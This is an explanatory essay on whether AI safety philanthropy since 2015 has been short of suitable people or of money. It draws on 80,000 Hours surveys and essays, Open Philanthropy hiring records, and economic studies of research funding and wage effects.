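# Short of people or short of money? How AI safety funders answered, 2015 to 2026

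## What it means to lack people or to lack money

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including through people losing control of it. The field includes technical research on AI systems, policy work, public advocacy, and the management and administration that support them. AI companies and governments pay for part of this work. Philanthropists pay for much of the rest, and since about 2015 they have argued over whether the field is short of people or money. Some held that money was plentiful and suitable people were rare, while others held that suitable people were going without funding. The disagreement mattered for spending because funders gave a shortage of people as their main reason for supporting pipeline programmes, which are courses, fellowships, student groups and similar schemes meant to bring people into AI safety work.

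Much of this philanthropy came out of effective altruism, a movement that emerged around 2010 among people who wanted to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Its early members thought mainly about money. Their most distinctive career idea was "earning to give", which meant taking a well-paid job to donate a large part of the salary. Money was short at that stage. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, recalled in its interview *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* that nobody in the movement had much money around 2012 and that the charity's own staff started on about £15,000 a year.

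Then large donors arrived. The biggest in AI safety has been Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In 2015 it was giving away tens of millions of dollars a year across all its causes, and Todd estimated in 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) that it might eventually give as much as $8 billion. The much smaller Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) collects donations and makes small grants, many to individual researchers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money that comes largely from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Elon Musk gave $10 million for safety research in 2015 through the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. The FTX Future Fund operated for most of 2022 with money from a cryptocurrency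 exchange that went bankrupt that November.

### Two organisations and a definition

The usual illustration comes from Effective Altruism Concepts' *Talent constraints vs funding constraints*. Two organisations each have ten staff and want to grow. Organisation A is talent-constrained. It has $5 million a year but has spent a year trying to hire without finding anyone suitable. Organisation B is funding-constrained. It has under $1 million a year, just enough to cover its current costs, and has had to turn away several suitable people who wrote to ask for work.

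Most organisations sit somewhere between the two, so donors need a test that works for those cases. Under the test in Todd's 2015 essay, a cause is short of a given kind of worker if one more paid worker of that kind would produce much more progress than extra funding equal to the worker's salary. Todd also stated the test in terms of elasticities, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a one per cent change in another. A cause is short of these workers if one per cent more of them would raise output by much more than one per cent more spending on their wages.

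Such a gap is odd because an employer who could always hire more workers would keep doing so until the last one was worth about as much as their salary. Calling a field talent-constrained therefore means that employers cannot hire enough suitable people at the going rate. Todd gave reasons why this might be true of AI safety. The skills took years to acquire, and few people were interested. Progress in the research was also hard to judge from day to day, so a funder who hired computer scientists with no concern about the problem could not easily tell whether they were working on the right things. Suitable people therefore had to be committed as well as able, which made the pool much smaller.

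One weakness of the test is that the answer depends heavily on which worker one has in mind. 80,000 Hours asked four professors of biomedical research how much annual funding they would give up for an especially good researcher. The lowest answer was around £100,000, and two were in the millions. The best researchers produce far more than the average, as Todd later remarked of the same interviews, but a laboratory pays them much the same. By that standard almost any field is short of people, since it would like another exceptional worker at a normal salary. The standard is little help in judging whether an extra competent person is worth more than the money.

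*Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, published by 80,000 Hours in November 2018, used a second definition, under which an organisation is talent-constrained when someone who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more by taking it than by earning to give. This compares the job with what the person could donate, which may be far more or far less than the job's salary. If a software engineer who could donate $300,000 a year and a philosophy graduate who could donate $5,000 were equally good at the same job, the organisation would look short of money to the engineer and short of people to the graduate. What follows uses the salary version.

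### Why an organisation can lack both

An organisation can be short of both people and money, or of neither. Suppose, much as in an example from the 2018 article, that an organisation has a simple programme it could expand almost without limit, but the programme needs expensive staff with a rare skill that is hard to test for. More money would help, because the organisation cannot pay for all the suitable people it has already found, and finding more such people would help too. The article also reports that several organisations in a survey that year said neither hiring nor funding was holding them back. An organisation may have money and good applicants but lack managers to supervise them, or a clear enough plan to give them something to do.

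Much of the confusion comes from the word "talent". By 2018, 80,000 Hours thought that fields are short of particular skills and rarely of talent in general. For AI, it listed machine-learning researchers who understood the safety problem, people who could run a non-profit with fewer than fifty staff, government-policy specialists, and strategy researchers who could turn a vague worry into questions that others could work on. A surplus of one of these doesn't relieve a shortage of another. The more specific the requirements, the harder a post is to fill and the more good applicants an employer will reject, even as it truthfully reports a shortage.

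The time horizon also matters. An employer asked about shortages usually thinks of the next year or so, while a student deciding what to study needs to know about the next five to twenty. The 2018 article described posts that had been hard to fill a couple of years earlier but now drew so many good applicants that employers could not tell which were best. People who enter a training programme started in response to this year's vacancies will not be looking for jobs until a later year.

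### A field with 300 suitable people

As an invented example, suppose that a field has $100 million a year, each post costs $250,000 a year including overheads, and 300 people in the world are suitable for the work. The money covers 400 posts, but the field can fill only 300, at a cost of $75 million, which leaves 100 posts empty and $25 million unspent. The field could hire another suitable person immediately, but another $10 million would not help it fill any more posts.

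If the budget is halved to $50 million, it covers 200 posts and leaves 100 suitable people without funding. Everyone in the field would correctly say that it was short of money, although nobody's ability has changed. The shortage changes from people to money when the budget falls below $75 million. A field with a budget near that figure can move back and forth between the two conditions within a couple of years, depending on what its donors' assets are worth.

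If employers in the $100 million example bid against each other to fill their empty posts, the cost of a post could rise to about $333,000. The whole budget would then go on the same 300 people. There would be no vacancies or unspent money, but the field would do the same amount of work as before. It would also be more vulnerable to funding cuts. If donors then halved the budget and pay did not fall, $50 million would support 150 people, instead of the 200 it would have supported at the old rate.

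That last case is the extreme in which higher pay attracts nobody new. If each one per cent rise in pay brought in half a per cent more suitable people, $100 million would employ roughly 330 people at about $303,000 each. A budget a third larger than $75 million would then hire a tenth more people. How far money can relieve a shortage of people depends on how strongly the supply of suitable people responds to pay.

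### Whether higher pay brings in more people

Vipul Naik, an early writer on the question, objected that organisations that call themselves talent-constrained may simply be paying too little. The 2018 article answered that raising pay to attract one more person can be expensive. An employer with ten equally paid staff who offers 10 per cent more to attract an eleventh will, in fairness, have to raise everyone's pay. The wage bill rises from ten old salaries to 12.1, so the new person costs 2.1 old salaries. If supply responds less strongly to pay, and attracting the eleventh person takes a 40 per cent raise, that person costs 5.4 old salaries.

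This is a fair defence of not raising pay, but it also weakens the original claim. Todd's test compares a worker's value with their salary. If the true cost of one more worker is two or five salaries, an organisation can pass the test and still have no good reason to spend more on hiring.

Economists have studied the same problem on a much larger scale in government spending on science. Paul Romer's *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (2001) starts from the identity that, if researchers are the main input, spending equals the number of researchers times their average wage. When the number of researchers is fixed, any increase in spending goes entirely into wages. A firm or laboratory that receives a grant can hire more people only by taking them from other employers.

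Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found evidence that this happens in the short run. He compared the wages of scientific workers in a US household survey with changes in federal research spending. That spending rose by 11 per cent as a share of national income during the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984. Goolsbee's estimates, as Romer reports them, imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 per cent and aeronautical engineers' by 5 per cent. According to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article on the findings, there was no such rise for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence. This makes it less likely that pay was rising for all engineers regardless of defence spending. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of the effect of research subsidies could be 30 to 50 per cent too high.

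The doubling of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) budget gives a less bleak picture. The NIH is the main public funder of American biomedical research, and its annual spending rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) puts the real increase at 76 per cent by consumer prices and 66 per cent by an index of biomedical research costs. The second figure is lower because research costs, including wages, rose faster than consumer prices, but this extra inflation used up only a modest part of the money. The rest paid for more research inputs, including people. Many were postdoctoral researchers from abroad, about half of whom had trained outside the United States. The number of principal investigators, the senior scientists who run laboratories, barely changed.

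Even so, applicants' chances barely changed. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) compares 2003 with the average for 1995 to 1998. The NIH made 47 per cent more awards in 2003, and the average award was 23 per cent larger after inflation, but applications rose by 43 per cent, so the success rate only went from 29 to 30 per cent. Someone who measured the shortage of money by the share of applications that failed would have seen almost no change, despite one of the largest funding increases in the history of American science.

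A funder can also try to draw established researchers from neighbouring subjects. That too is expensive, according to *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), a study of how scientists responded when the NIH offered money for work on specified topics. An early draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that getting a scientist to make what Myers called a qualitatively small change of direction took four times the usual funds, an extra $1 million a year. The published version still finds that switching costs are large, but adds that the scientists who took such grants seem to have been productive enough to make up for them.

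None of these studies measures AI safety, and it is hard to say whether the supply of workers there would respond to pay faster or slower than in the fields they cover. It might respond faster than in physics, because the field is tiny beside the software and machine-learning workforce around it, and people have entered it without a doctorate. Todd's point about commitment is a reason to doubt this. If only people who care about the problem are worth hiring, a higher salary enlarges the pool of applicants more than the pool of suitable ones.

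### The case for paying to train people

Romer objected to subsidising only the demand for scientists, and proposed that the government also pay to increase the supply, through training grants and fellowships. AI safety funders who backed pipeline programmes reasoned in much the same way. Set out in full, their argument has four premises:

1. Money is available.
2. Suitable people are scarce.
3. Programmes turn money into people.
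4. The people they produce are of the kind that is scarce.

All four have to hold. Public debate has mostly been about the first two, but a field with spare money and a real shortage of staff can still waste what it spends on training.

The best evidence on whether money is available is the funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will still make a grant. When a funder starts to refuse proposals it would have accepted a year earlier, as happened in late 2022, money has become scarcer. A large endowment is weaker evidence, because a foundation may be saving for later years or may have too few grantmakers to spend the money well, a common complaint by 2026. The money must also still be available when trainees finish. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) found that American students entered biomedical doctorates in response to pay and jobs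 at the time of entry, with no sign that they foresaw the job market six years later. Many graduated just as the NIH budget stopped growing.

Todd proposed finding out whether suitable people are scarce by asking the leaders of organisations how they would trade extra funding against extra hires. Such answers are easy to collect, but they are hypothetical, and a leader who imagines an exceptional hire will name a larger sum than one who imagines a typical hire. 80,000 Hours pointed out in 2018 that an organisation may value a recent recruit highly and still not want to recruit now, because a hiring round takes time and can go wrong. Records of how long a post stood open, what it paid, and how far the runner-up fell short of the person hired would be stronger evidence. If the runner-up was nearly as good, one more applicant of the same standard would add almost nothing.

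Measuring whether programmes turn money into people requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without them. A list of former participants who now work in the field is not enough, since some would have come anyway. A better design compares applicants who narrowly got in with applicants who narrowly missed. Freeman and Van Reenen describe a study of this kind by Jacob and Lefgren, who found that scientists who had just won an NIH grant published only slightly more than those who had just failed to. Enrolment figures are a poor substitute for such a comparison. Blume-Kohout and Clack estimated that each extra student place funded by the NIH brought in about one extra student, yet a 1 per cent rise in the share of students with NIH support was associated with nearly 2 per cent fewer completed doctorates six years later, relative to the number who had enrolled. They suspected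 that the extra students were weaker candidates. The completion estimate rests on only five yearly observations, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but any programme could enrol more people than it trains.

Testing the last premise means comparing the posts that employers cannot fill with the posts that graduates of the programmes take. If employers want people who can lead a research team and the programmes produce people who need a team leader, each cohort makes the shortage worse. American biomedicine had this problem before the budget doubled and still had it afterwards. There was roughly one postdoctoral researcher for every two tenured life scientists in 1987 and about three for every four by 1999. Around three-quarters of postdoctoral researchers in the 1970s went on to academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen thought that no more than 20 to 30 per cent of the larger number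 in the 2000s could expect a position in academic research. Hur and colleagues found that postdoctoral researchers stayed longer in their temporary posts after the budget doubled, and that how much they published did not change significantly overall.

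## 2015 to 2020: surveys report a shortage of people, and rejected applicants dispute it

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought by 2013 that effective altruism needed other things more than money. He said that year that GiveWell itself was "a little bit money heavy and knowledge poor". Todd quoted the remark in his 2015 essay for 80,000 Hours, where he extended the argument to most of the movement's causes and devoted one paragraph to AI safety.

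Todd's evidence there was mostly about what funders were doing. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge had recently won large grants for safety research, and he thought they might not find good people for all the posts. After Musk gave $10 million, Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, which it thought was enough to fund the remaining high-quality proposals. Todd also knew of other large funders, including billionaires, who wanted to pay for safety research but saw too few able people to fund.

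The Open Philanthropy gift is the best of this evidence. A funder that could have given far more looked at what Musk's money had left unfunded and decided that $1 million would cover everything good. The vacancies at FHI and CSER were a prediction, and nobody could check what the unnamed billionaires believed. Todd added that some other funders doubted whether the research could make progress at all, and that earlier demonstrations of progress had brought in a lot of money. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case, because the field does not yet have the money that donors withhold until someone shows results.

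He expected the shortage of people to get worse over the next two to five years. He estimated that donations from people earning to give would rise about tenfold in a couple of years, and Open Philanthropy planned to increase its giving from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He knew of nothing that would increase direct work (research, policy, advocacy and so on) as fast. He concluded that fewer people should earn to give and more should learn the skills that organisations lacked. He conceded that only people with the missing skill can fill a talent gap, whereas anyone with money can help to fill a funding gap. This drawback would matter a great deal by 2019.

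Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky led, made AI risk a major priority in 2016. Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that much of the near-term goal was to get more people thinking about how to reduce the risks, particularly people with strong technical backgrounds. He thought a larger field would be worth having later even if its early work proved useless. He listed "pipeline building" among the kinds of grant he expected to make. He did not say how many people were already in the field or estimate how many it needed.

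Karnofsky also explained the shortage differently from Todd. He thought that academic AI research gave people little incentive to work on these risks. Many strong academics had applied for the grants that the Future of Life Institute offered with Musk's money the year before. Open Philanthropy had since asked 35 AI researchers for a conversation, focusing on likely sceptics. Most of the 25 who agreed had never spent much time on the subject. If able people exist but have no reason to take an interest, grants, posts and fellowships might attract them, and money can partly fix the shortage. He also believed that some existing safety organisations had substantial room for more funding.

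Karnofsky described senior staff time at Open Philanthropy as scarcer than money, and he saw few "shovel-ready" grants, meaning grants that staff could investigate and recommend quickly. The same complaint came up again in 2019, in an argument about who should assess new projects, and again in 2026.

### Asking the people who run the organisations

80,000 Hours tried to measure the shortage by surveying leaders for *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017). Thirty-eight people filled in the questionnaire, most of them at an invitation-only forum in Oakland in August 2017, and six declined. The respondents came from 17 organisations, plus a few independent researchers and two major donors. On a scale from 0 to 4 for how much each problem held their organisation back, leaders gave a lack of suitable people an average of 2.5 and a lack of money 1.2.

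They also estimated how much more good their organisation would do over three years with twice the funding, or with twice as many applicants of the same quality. The 18 who answered gave median figures of 28 per cent for money and 40 per cent for applicants. When 80,000 Hours weighted the answers by the organisation's budget, the averages were 28 and 49 per cent. The difference is in the direction Todd expected, but it does not settle his question. His test compares one more worker with that worker's salary, while the survey question left out the cost of doubling the pool of applicants, which might be far more or far less than the cost of doubling a budget. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that people might have understood the doubling in quite different ways.

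80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) reported the following year's results. About two-thirds of those invited took part, 37 people in all, and their average ratings were 2.8 for the shortage of people and 1.5 for the shortage of money, both slightly higher than before. The 2019 survey used a new scale from 1 to 5, and leaders were at 3 for people and 1 for money. A 1 for money meant that cost was never a practical limit. A 5 for people would have meant that an organisation could get none of the staff it needed to grow, or was losing good ones, so a 3 indicates moderate difficulty.

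All three surveys agree on the direction, and the unweighted figures barely changed between 2017 and 2018. It is less clear how well they apply to AI safety. Of the 37 respondents in 2018, only seven worked at organisations doing AI or AI safety research: two at FHI and one each at AI Impacts, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Another four worked at Open Philanthropy and three at 80,000 Hours. The rest included people who ran groups working on global health, animal welfare and the growth of the movement. Every respondent was on the employers' or funders' side of the market, and 80,000 Hours published no separate averages for AI.

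The 2018 survey also asked leaders to pick up to six kinds of worker their own organisation would need more of over the next five years. Operations and management each got 20 votes and generalist researchers 19, against 11 for technical expertise in AI. For the movement as a whole, 23 leaders picked government and policy experts, but only seven picked them for their own organisation. Nobody thought the movement needed more people who were extremely enthusiastic about effective altruism, and philosophers came last for the second year running.

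These answers had some effect on recruitment. In both years leaders were less concerned about reaching new people than about getting those already involved to work full-time on the most important problems, and then helping them achieve more. 80,000 Hours agreed, and aimed its material less at newcomers and more at readers closer to changing careers. By 2017 Open Philanthropy had also begun to fund the charities that built up the movement, sometimes covering half their budgets.

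### Pricing a hire in donations

The survey question that drew the most attention asked leaders to put a price on a recent recruit. In the 2018 version, they imagined a typical recent junior or senior hire having to stop work for three years, for them or for anyone else. They then named the sum that their organisation would have to receive today to make up for the loss. 80,000 Hours reported these answers for the two years:

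| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior hire, 2017 (23 answers) | $30,000 | $250,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Junior hire, 2018 (26 answers) | $60,000 | $450,000 | $3,210,000 |
| Senior hire, 2017 (24 answers) | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $19,000,000 |
| Senior hire, 2018 (27 answers) | $380,000 | $3,000,000 | $20,000,000 |

Spread over three years, the 2018 medians come to $150,000 a year for a junior hire and $1 million a year for a senior one. Nine of the 27 people who priced a senior hire said $10 million or more. The sharp rise in the medians between the two surveys is weak evidence of a worsening shortage, because the samples were small and not identical, and some respondents had probably seen the earlier results. The 2017 survey also used a milder scenario. It asked leaders to imagine that the person had not been available to hire, while the 2018 survey asked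 them to imagine losing a colleague who was already at work.

Respondents also said how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add someone to the community who could get a technical AI safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million, with a tenth of answers below about $350,000 and a tenth above $8.2 million. For someone who could join a strategy research team at OpenAI, DeepMind or FHI, the median was $1.43 million. These sums depend on what else Open Philanthropy would have done with the money. Some respondents may have imagined it cutting that year's grants to similar work, and others giving slightly less to global health thirty years later, which would make $2.5 million seem a much smaller sacrifice.

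The same difficulty helps to explain why answers to the main question differed by a factor of fifty or more. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?*, published in May 2019, points out that an organisation that can raise money whenever it wants has little use for an extra million, so its leader will name a huge sum even for an ordinary employee, while a leader struggling to pay salaries will name a small sum for an excellent one. In principle, respondents should have taken into account that they could pass the money to someone who needed it more, but 80,000 Hours suspected that many did not.

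The jobs differed too. "Junior" roles included research assistants, event organisers and web developers, while "senior" roles ranged from directors of operations to founders. Even within one job, small differences in output can produce large differences in net value, because a manager's time is a more or less fixed cost. 80,000 Hours gave a made-up example of three candidates who would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, and who would each take up $100,000 worth of a manager's time. Their net value would be $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The best candidate would produce 36 per cent more than the runner-up but have five times the net value.

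Most respondents seem to have spent only a couple of minutes on the question. 80,000 Hours thought it quite likely that respondents had got their own valuations wrong, perhaps because losing a colleague is easier to picture than the uses of a hypothetical donation. It still defended the general size of the figures, using GiveWell as an example. GiveWell had about 25 staff and directed some $100 million a year to charities, or $4 million for each employee, so someone who improved its recommendations by a few per cent could be worth millions over three years. That reasoning works for an organisation that directs a lot of other people's money, but it is little help in valuing a safety researcher, whose output nobody could measure in dollars.

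### If hires are worth so much, why not hire faster?

Readers soon noticed that the organisations reporting these sums were growing slowly and turning away people who looked well qualified. 80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* (2018; "EA" stands for effective altruism) tried to explain this. It estimated that the organisations had hired 30 to 50 people over the past year, which was more than critics supposed but still far from rapid hiring.

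The explanation was that the survey had asked about people who had already been selected and trained and had turned out well, and a new recruit might not. Senior staff would have to run the search, then train the person and supervise them for a long time before trusting them with anything important. One bad hire could undo the work of several good ones. The organisations all had fewer than 30 staff and could absorb only so many newcomers a year without confusion and quarrels, so one with three places a year would care a great deal about getting the best three people and still reject the fourth.

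The staff member who wrote the survey question agreed in the comments below the article that the framing was probably a mistake. He had asked about past hires because he thought leaders could judge them more reliably than future ones, but the two valuations differ much more than most readers realized.

Alex, a commenter who had worked on recruitment at an organisation outside the movement, thought the explanation weakened the original argument more than 80,000 Hours admitted. Alex argued that every burden that hiring places on an organisation reduces the net benefit of joining it, while someone who stays in a well-paid job and donates imposes none of those burdens. If managers were already dividing their time sensibly between hiring and other work, one more recruit would be worth only about as much as the work the managers gave up to hire them. Todd answered that the correction was small.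 A hiring round might take a month of senior staff time, and if a senior month is worth five junior months, the value of a junior hire over 36 months falls by five thirty-sixths, or 14 per cent.

Todd's arithmetic covers only the hiring round. He assumed that leaders had already subtracted the cost of managing the person afterwards when they named their figure, but nobody had checked. His organisation wrote a few months later that respondents could very easily forget this cost altogether. Alex seems to have had the stronger case, at least about whether the published numbers could guide anyone's choice of career. 80,000 Hours later said that nobody should rely on their precise size.

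The other obvious remedy was to pay more. In 2017 leaders who felt a strong shortage of people explained how they might use extra money for recruitment, and 80,000 Hours published 16 of their answers. Several said they would have to raise everyone's salary to be fair to existing staff. One faced an institutional pay limit. Another worried about looking bad to donors, and thought the most suitable candidates were also the most altruistic, and so the least interested in pay. The only leader to offer numbers guessed that raising salaries by 50 per cent might bring in 10 per cent more hires and increase total costs by about 30 per cent.

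Other leaders had ideas for spending the money. They would run training programmes that paid proper salaries, endow university chairs and fellowships, try out more researchers whose ability was uncertain, or spend less of their own time on fundraising and more on hiring. Todd had written in 2015 that higher salaries would not help much with AI safety, and most of the answers support that view. But some of these leaders could have slowly built more capacity with extra money.

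### Twenty applications and no offers

In February 2019 an anonymous German medical graduate published *After one year of applying for EA jobs* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. By early 2020 it was the site's most upvoted post. The author had applied for 20 positions in a year and received no offers. The applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work, and only four of the employers paid for any of that time. The author had ranked 16th out of about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. The author also knew several people with similar records who had failed every time.

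According to the post, the movement had told people that their earlier plans for doing good were probably not very good, that the long-term future mattered most, and that this work badly needed them but did not need their money. After 20 rejections, the author wrote, the message seemed to be that the movement had needed capable people, but not the author.

Of the author's 20 applications, 15 ended in rejection, some after final interviews or two-day trials. The author withdrew three others, one employer decided to hire nobody, and another never replied. The jobs were in grantmaking, project management, operations, biosecurity and general research. A few supported work on AI, such as managing projects for FHI's AI governance group, but none was a technical AI safety research post. The account is therefore strong evidence against a shortage of bright, committed generalists, but almost no evidence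 about the researchers Todd described in 2015.

Another applicant posted figures underneath. They had spent at least 101 hours on applications in 2018. Open Philanthropy and OpenAI rejected them, but they won places on FHI's research scholars programme, a six-week summer fellowship and a short AI safety camp. Because they had been successful, they thought publishing the numbers was worth some personal risk. Other employers' experience supported the original post. The Effective Altruism Foundation advertised two jobs in late 2018, away from the movement's main centres, and had 66 applicants within two weeks. Peter Hurford, a co-founder of the non-profit Rethink Charity, reported no trouble finding junior staff and said he was also turning down strong senior applicants.

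The most detailed evidence came from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder. *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* (Muehlhauser, 2019) describes its attempt to hire generalist research analysts, which began in February 2018 and was one of its top priorities that year. More than a hundred applicants had very strong CVs and seemed committed to the mission. After remote work tests, Open Philanthropy interviewed 59 people, offered 17 a three-month trial, and hired five permanently. All five had joined by December, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*.

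Critics saw a hundred strong applicants for five jobs and concluded that there was no shortage. 80,000 Hours replied in 2020 that the number of applicants is weak evidence, since the people hired might have been much better than the rest, or the employer might have wanted more of them than it could take. Open Philanthropy's own account partly supports both sides. It judged the pool of available people to be strong, as the critics did, but its own ability to put them to work to be weak, which fits 80,000 Hours' second explanation. With billions of dollars behind it, Open Philanthropy could certainly afford more analysts, but it lacked people to train and supervise them.

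One participant in the 2018 discussion had already suggested how the surveys could be right even though able applicants were being rejected. Organisations would take almost anyone who could lead a research group, run operations or bring real expertise in a subject, but very few people could. These recruits needed little supervision, and some would supervise others. Many more people could do the junior jobs, but junior staff needed a good deal of supervision, so there could never be enough of these jobs for all the able applicants. A recent graduate who heard that the field was desperate for talent would assume this meant the junior jobs. 80,000 Hours estimated in May 2019 that the 20 or so organisations had between 20 and 40 openings a year and that fewer than one application in ten succeeded.

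### Too few people to judge projects

New organisations might be able to take on the applicants that existing ones could not. The following month, *EA is vetting-constrained* (2019), by the pseudonymous EA person, argued that the movement had billions of dollars and plenty of capable people looking for work, but too few organisations to bring them together. It attributed this to funders' standards, arguing that grantmakers did not have time to assess unfamiliar founders properly and so gave to established groups, which did not need the money. The manager of one community fund had recently given money to such groups and suggested that they might spend it on childcare and better electronics. EA person wanted funders to assess many more proposals and fund more new organisations, but described the whole argument as an impression and invited readers to disprove it.

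Two grantmakers partly disagreed. Denise Melchin, who helped run a fund for movement-building projects, said it received only about 12 applications in each round, so it had no great backlog to assess. She thought more mentoring and more effort to find people were needed. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy thought the argument was roughly right but that vetting was not precisely the problem. In her view, people often had a vague idea and needed help turning it into a workable project.

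Their objection changes the remedy. A funder with a backlog of good proposals needs more assessors, but one that receives half-formed ideas needs staff with the time and knowledge to help shape them, who are harder to find. Twelve applications a round is decent evidence against a backlog at that one small fund, though people who expect a refusal may never apply. In either case, the funders were short of experienced staff, much as Karnofsky had found in 2016.

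New projects may also have had less money available to them than the talk of billions implied. In its 2017 survey report, 80,000 Hours estimated that existing donors were giving only just enough to cover the large movement-building charities, and that there might be no large pool of money for newcomers. A founder with no track record could therefore be turned down for lack of money while the organisations in the leader surveys reported having plenty.

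### How replaceable is the best candidate?

Someone who takes a job adds only the difference between their work and what would have happened otherwise, which in a large hiring round usually means the runner-up's work. Even when a hundred strong people apply, the runner-up may not be nearly as good as the person hired. Todd examined how much the two differ in a 2019 article on the top candidates in large hiring rounds. He concluded that the answer "flips" with the distribution of ability among applicants, according to the article's title as listed with a 2020 podcast episode from 80,000 Hours.

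As an invented example, suppose that applicants' output follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Among ten applicants, the best will on average produce about 131 and the runner-up 120. Among a hundred, the figures are 150 and 143. The lead shrinks from 11 to 7 as the pool grows, and a lead of 7 is only 5 per cent of the runner-up's output, so it hardly matters which of the two gets the job.

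Now suppose output follows a log-normal distribution, in which each step up the scale multiplies output instead of adding to it. Suppose also that the middle applicant produces 100 and each standard deviation above that multiplies output by 2.7. With ten applicants, the best will typically produce about 470 and the runner-up 270. With a hundred, they will produce about 1,230 and 860. The best applicant's lead over the runner-up grows from 200 to 370, so the best applicant is harder to replace when more people apply.

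Research output seems to be very uneven. 80,000 Hours cited claims that some researchers produce a hundred times as much as others, which is much closer to the log-normal case. But people observe those differences after years of work, and an employer has to choose beforehand. In the log-normal round with a hundred applicants, the best produces 43 per cent more than the runner-up. If the employer's ranking has a correlation of only 0.5 with the scale of ability, its first choice will on average produce about 20 per cent more than its second. Muehlhauser reported that in most cases Open Philanthropy couldn't tell who would suit the job until about two months into the trial, after all the tests and interviews. Very good candidates may have been hard to replace, but employers could not reliably identify them.

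This also affects how far to trust an employer who says the person they hired was far better than the other applicants. The employer has seen only the hire at work and can't know how the others would have done. A participant in the 2018 discussion proposed replacing the question about donations with plainer ones about how hard jobs were to fill and how pay compared with what staff could earn elsewhere. The answers would have been closer to hiring records and much easier to check.

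### Which parts of the claim survived

In November 2018, 80,000 Hours gave up the claim that a field can be short of talent in general. It wrote that the growing confusion over "talent gaps" was partly its own fault, and Todd listed that claim first among nine misconceptions he set out to correct. In April 2019 the charity added a notice to the 2015 essay and both survey reports, warning that they might mislead anyone who read them without the correction. By then some readers had spent years planning careers around the earlier message.

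The forecast that money would grow much faster than the supply of people was only moderately accurate. The best available check is a survey of 22 people who were earning to give, including most of the large donors to the movement's own charities. They gave $5.6 million in 2016 and, according to figures 80,000 Hours later updated, $11.1 million in 2017. They expected to be giving $38.7 million a year within five years, which is fast growth but far short of tenfold in a couple of years. Many of the charities were growing by over 50 per cent a year, and 80,000 Hours warned that they could run short of money within five years if they found no new donors. Leaders had not felt such a shortage by 2019, largely because Open Philanthropy had increased its giving much as Todd expected.

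The claim that AI safety itself was short of people survived largely intact, but it was also largely untested. *EA doesn't have a talent gap*, a 2018 forum post, argued that each cause had its own gaps but still agreed with Todd that AI was short of people. Leaders put a higher median price on a technical safety researcher than on most other specialists they considered. But nobody published how long safety research jobs stayed vacant or how good the rejected applicants were, and the best-known rejections were for other kinds of work. The surveys can't safely be treated as a measurement of the field, because so few respondents worked in it.

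In AI policy, a real shortage of people can still leave no room for most of those who respond to it. Carrick Flynn, who worked at FHI, argued in 2017 that the subject needed a few people who could turn a confused mass of worries into clear questions. Until they had made progress, he thought, even extremely talented people would have little to do in most of the research, and institutions could not absorb many more of them. Afterwards, he expected, there would be work for a great many. Government was a partial exception. By 2019 the US Defense Department's new centre for AI was reportedly looking for up to 200 people, and philanthropists would not have to pay their salaries.

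Leaders also wanted people soon, which weakened the case for training new ones. In 2018 the median leader valued one good recruit now as highly as two of equal ability arriving two years later, according to 80,000 Hours. That implies a discount of 41 per cent a year, which would make a recruit arriving in five years worth less than a fifth of one arriving today. 80,000 Hours had little confidence in the figure, and some respondents had misread the question. Even a much lower rate would favour persuading experienced people to change jobs over recruiting undergraduates.

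By 2020 Todd thought the movement had first needed money, then talented people willing to work on whatever was most pressing, and now needed particular skills and the capacity to use them. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of his view, the main shortages were organisational capacity, infrastructure, managers who could train others, and specialists who could start at once. Graduates of a student programme would need years of further experience before they could work as managers or specialists, and until then they would need managers themselves.

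## 2021 to November 2022: plentiful money pays for recruitment and training

Around 2019 Todd had wondered whether the supply of people was catching up with the supply of money, because no new donor as large as Good Ventures had appeared. By July 2021 he had changed his mind. Technology shares had risen sharply, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he would give away most of a fortune that Forbes put at about $16 billion. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruist causes and that about 7,400 people were active in the movement.

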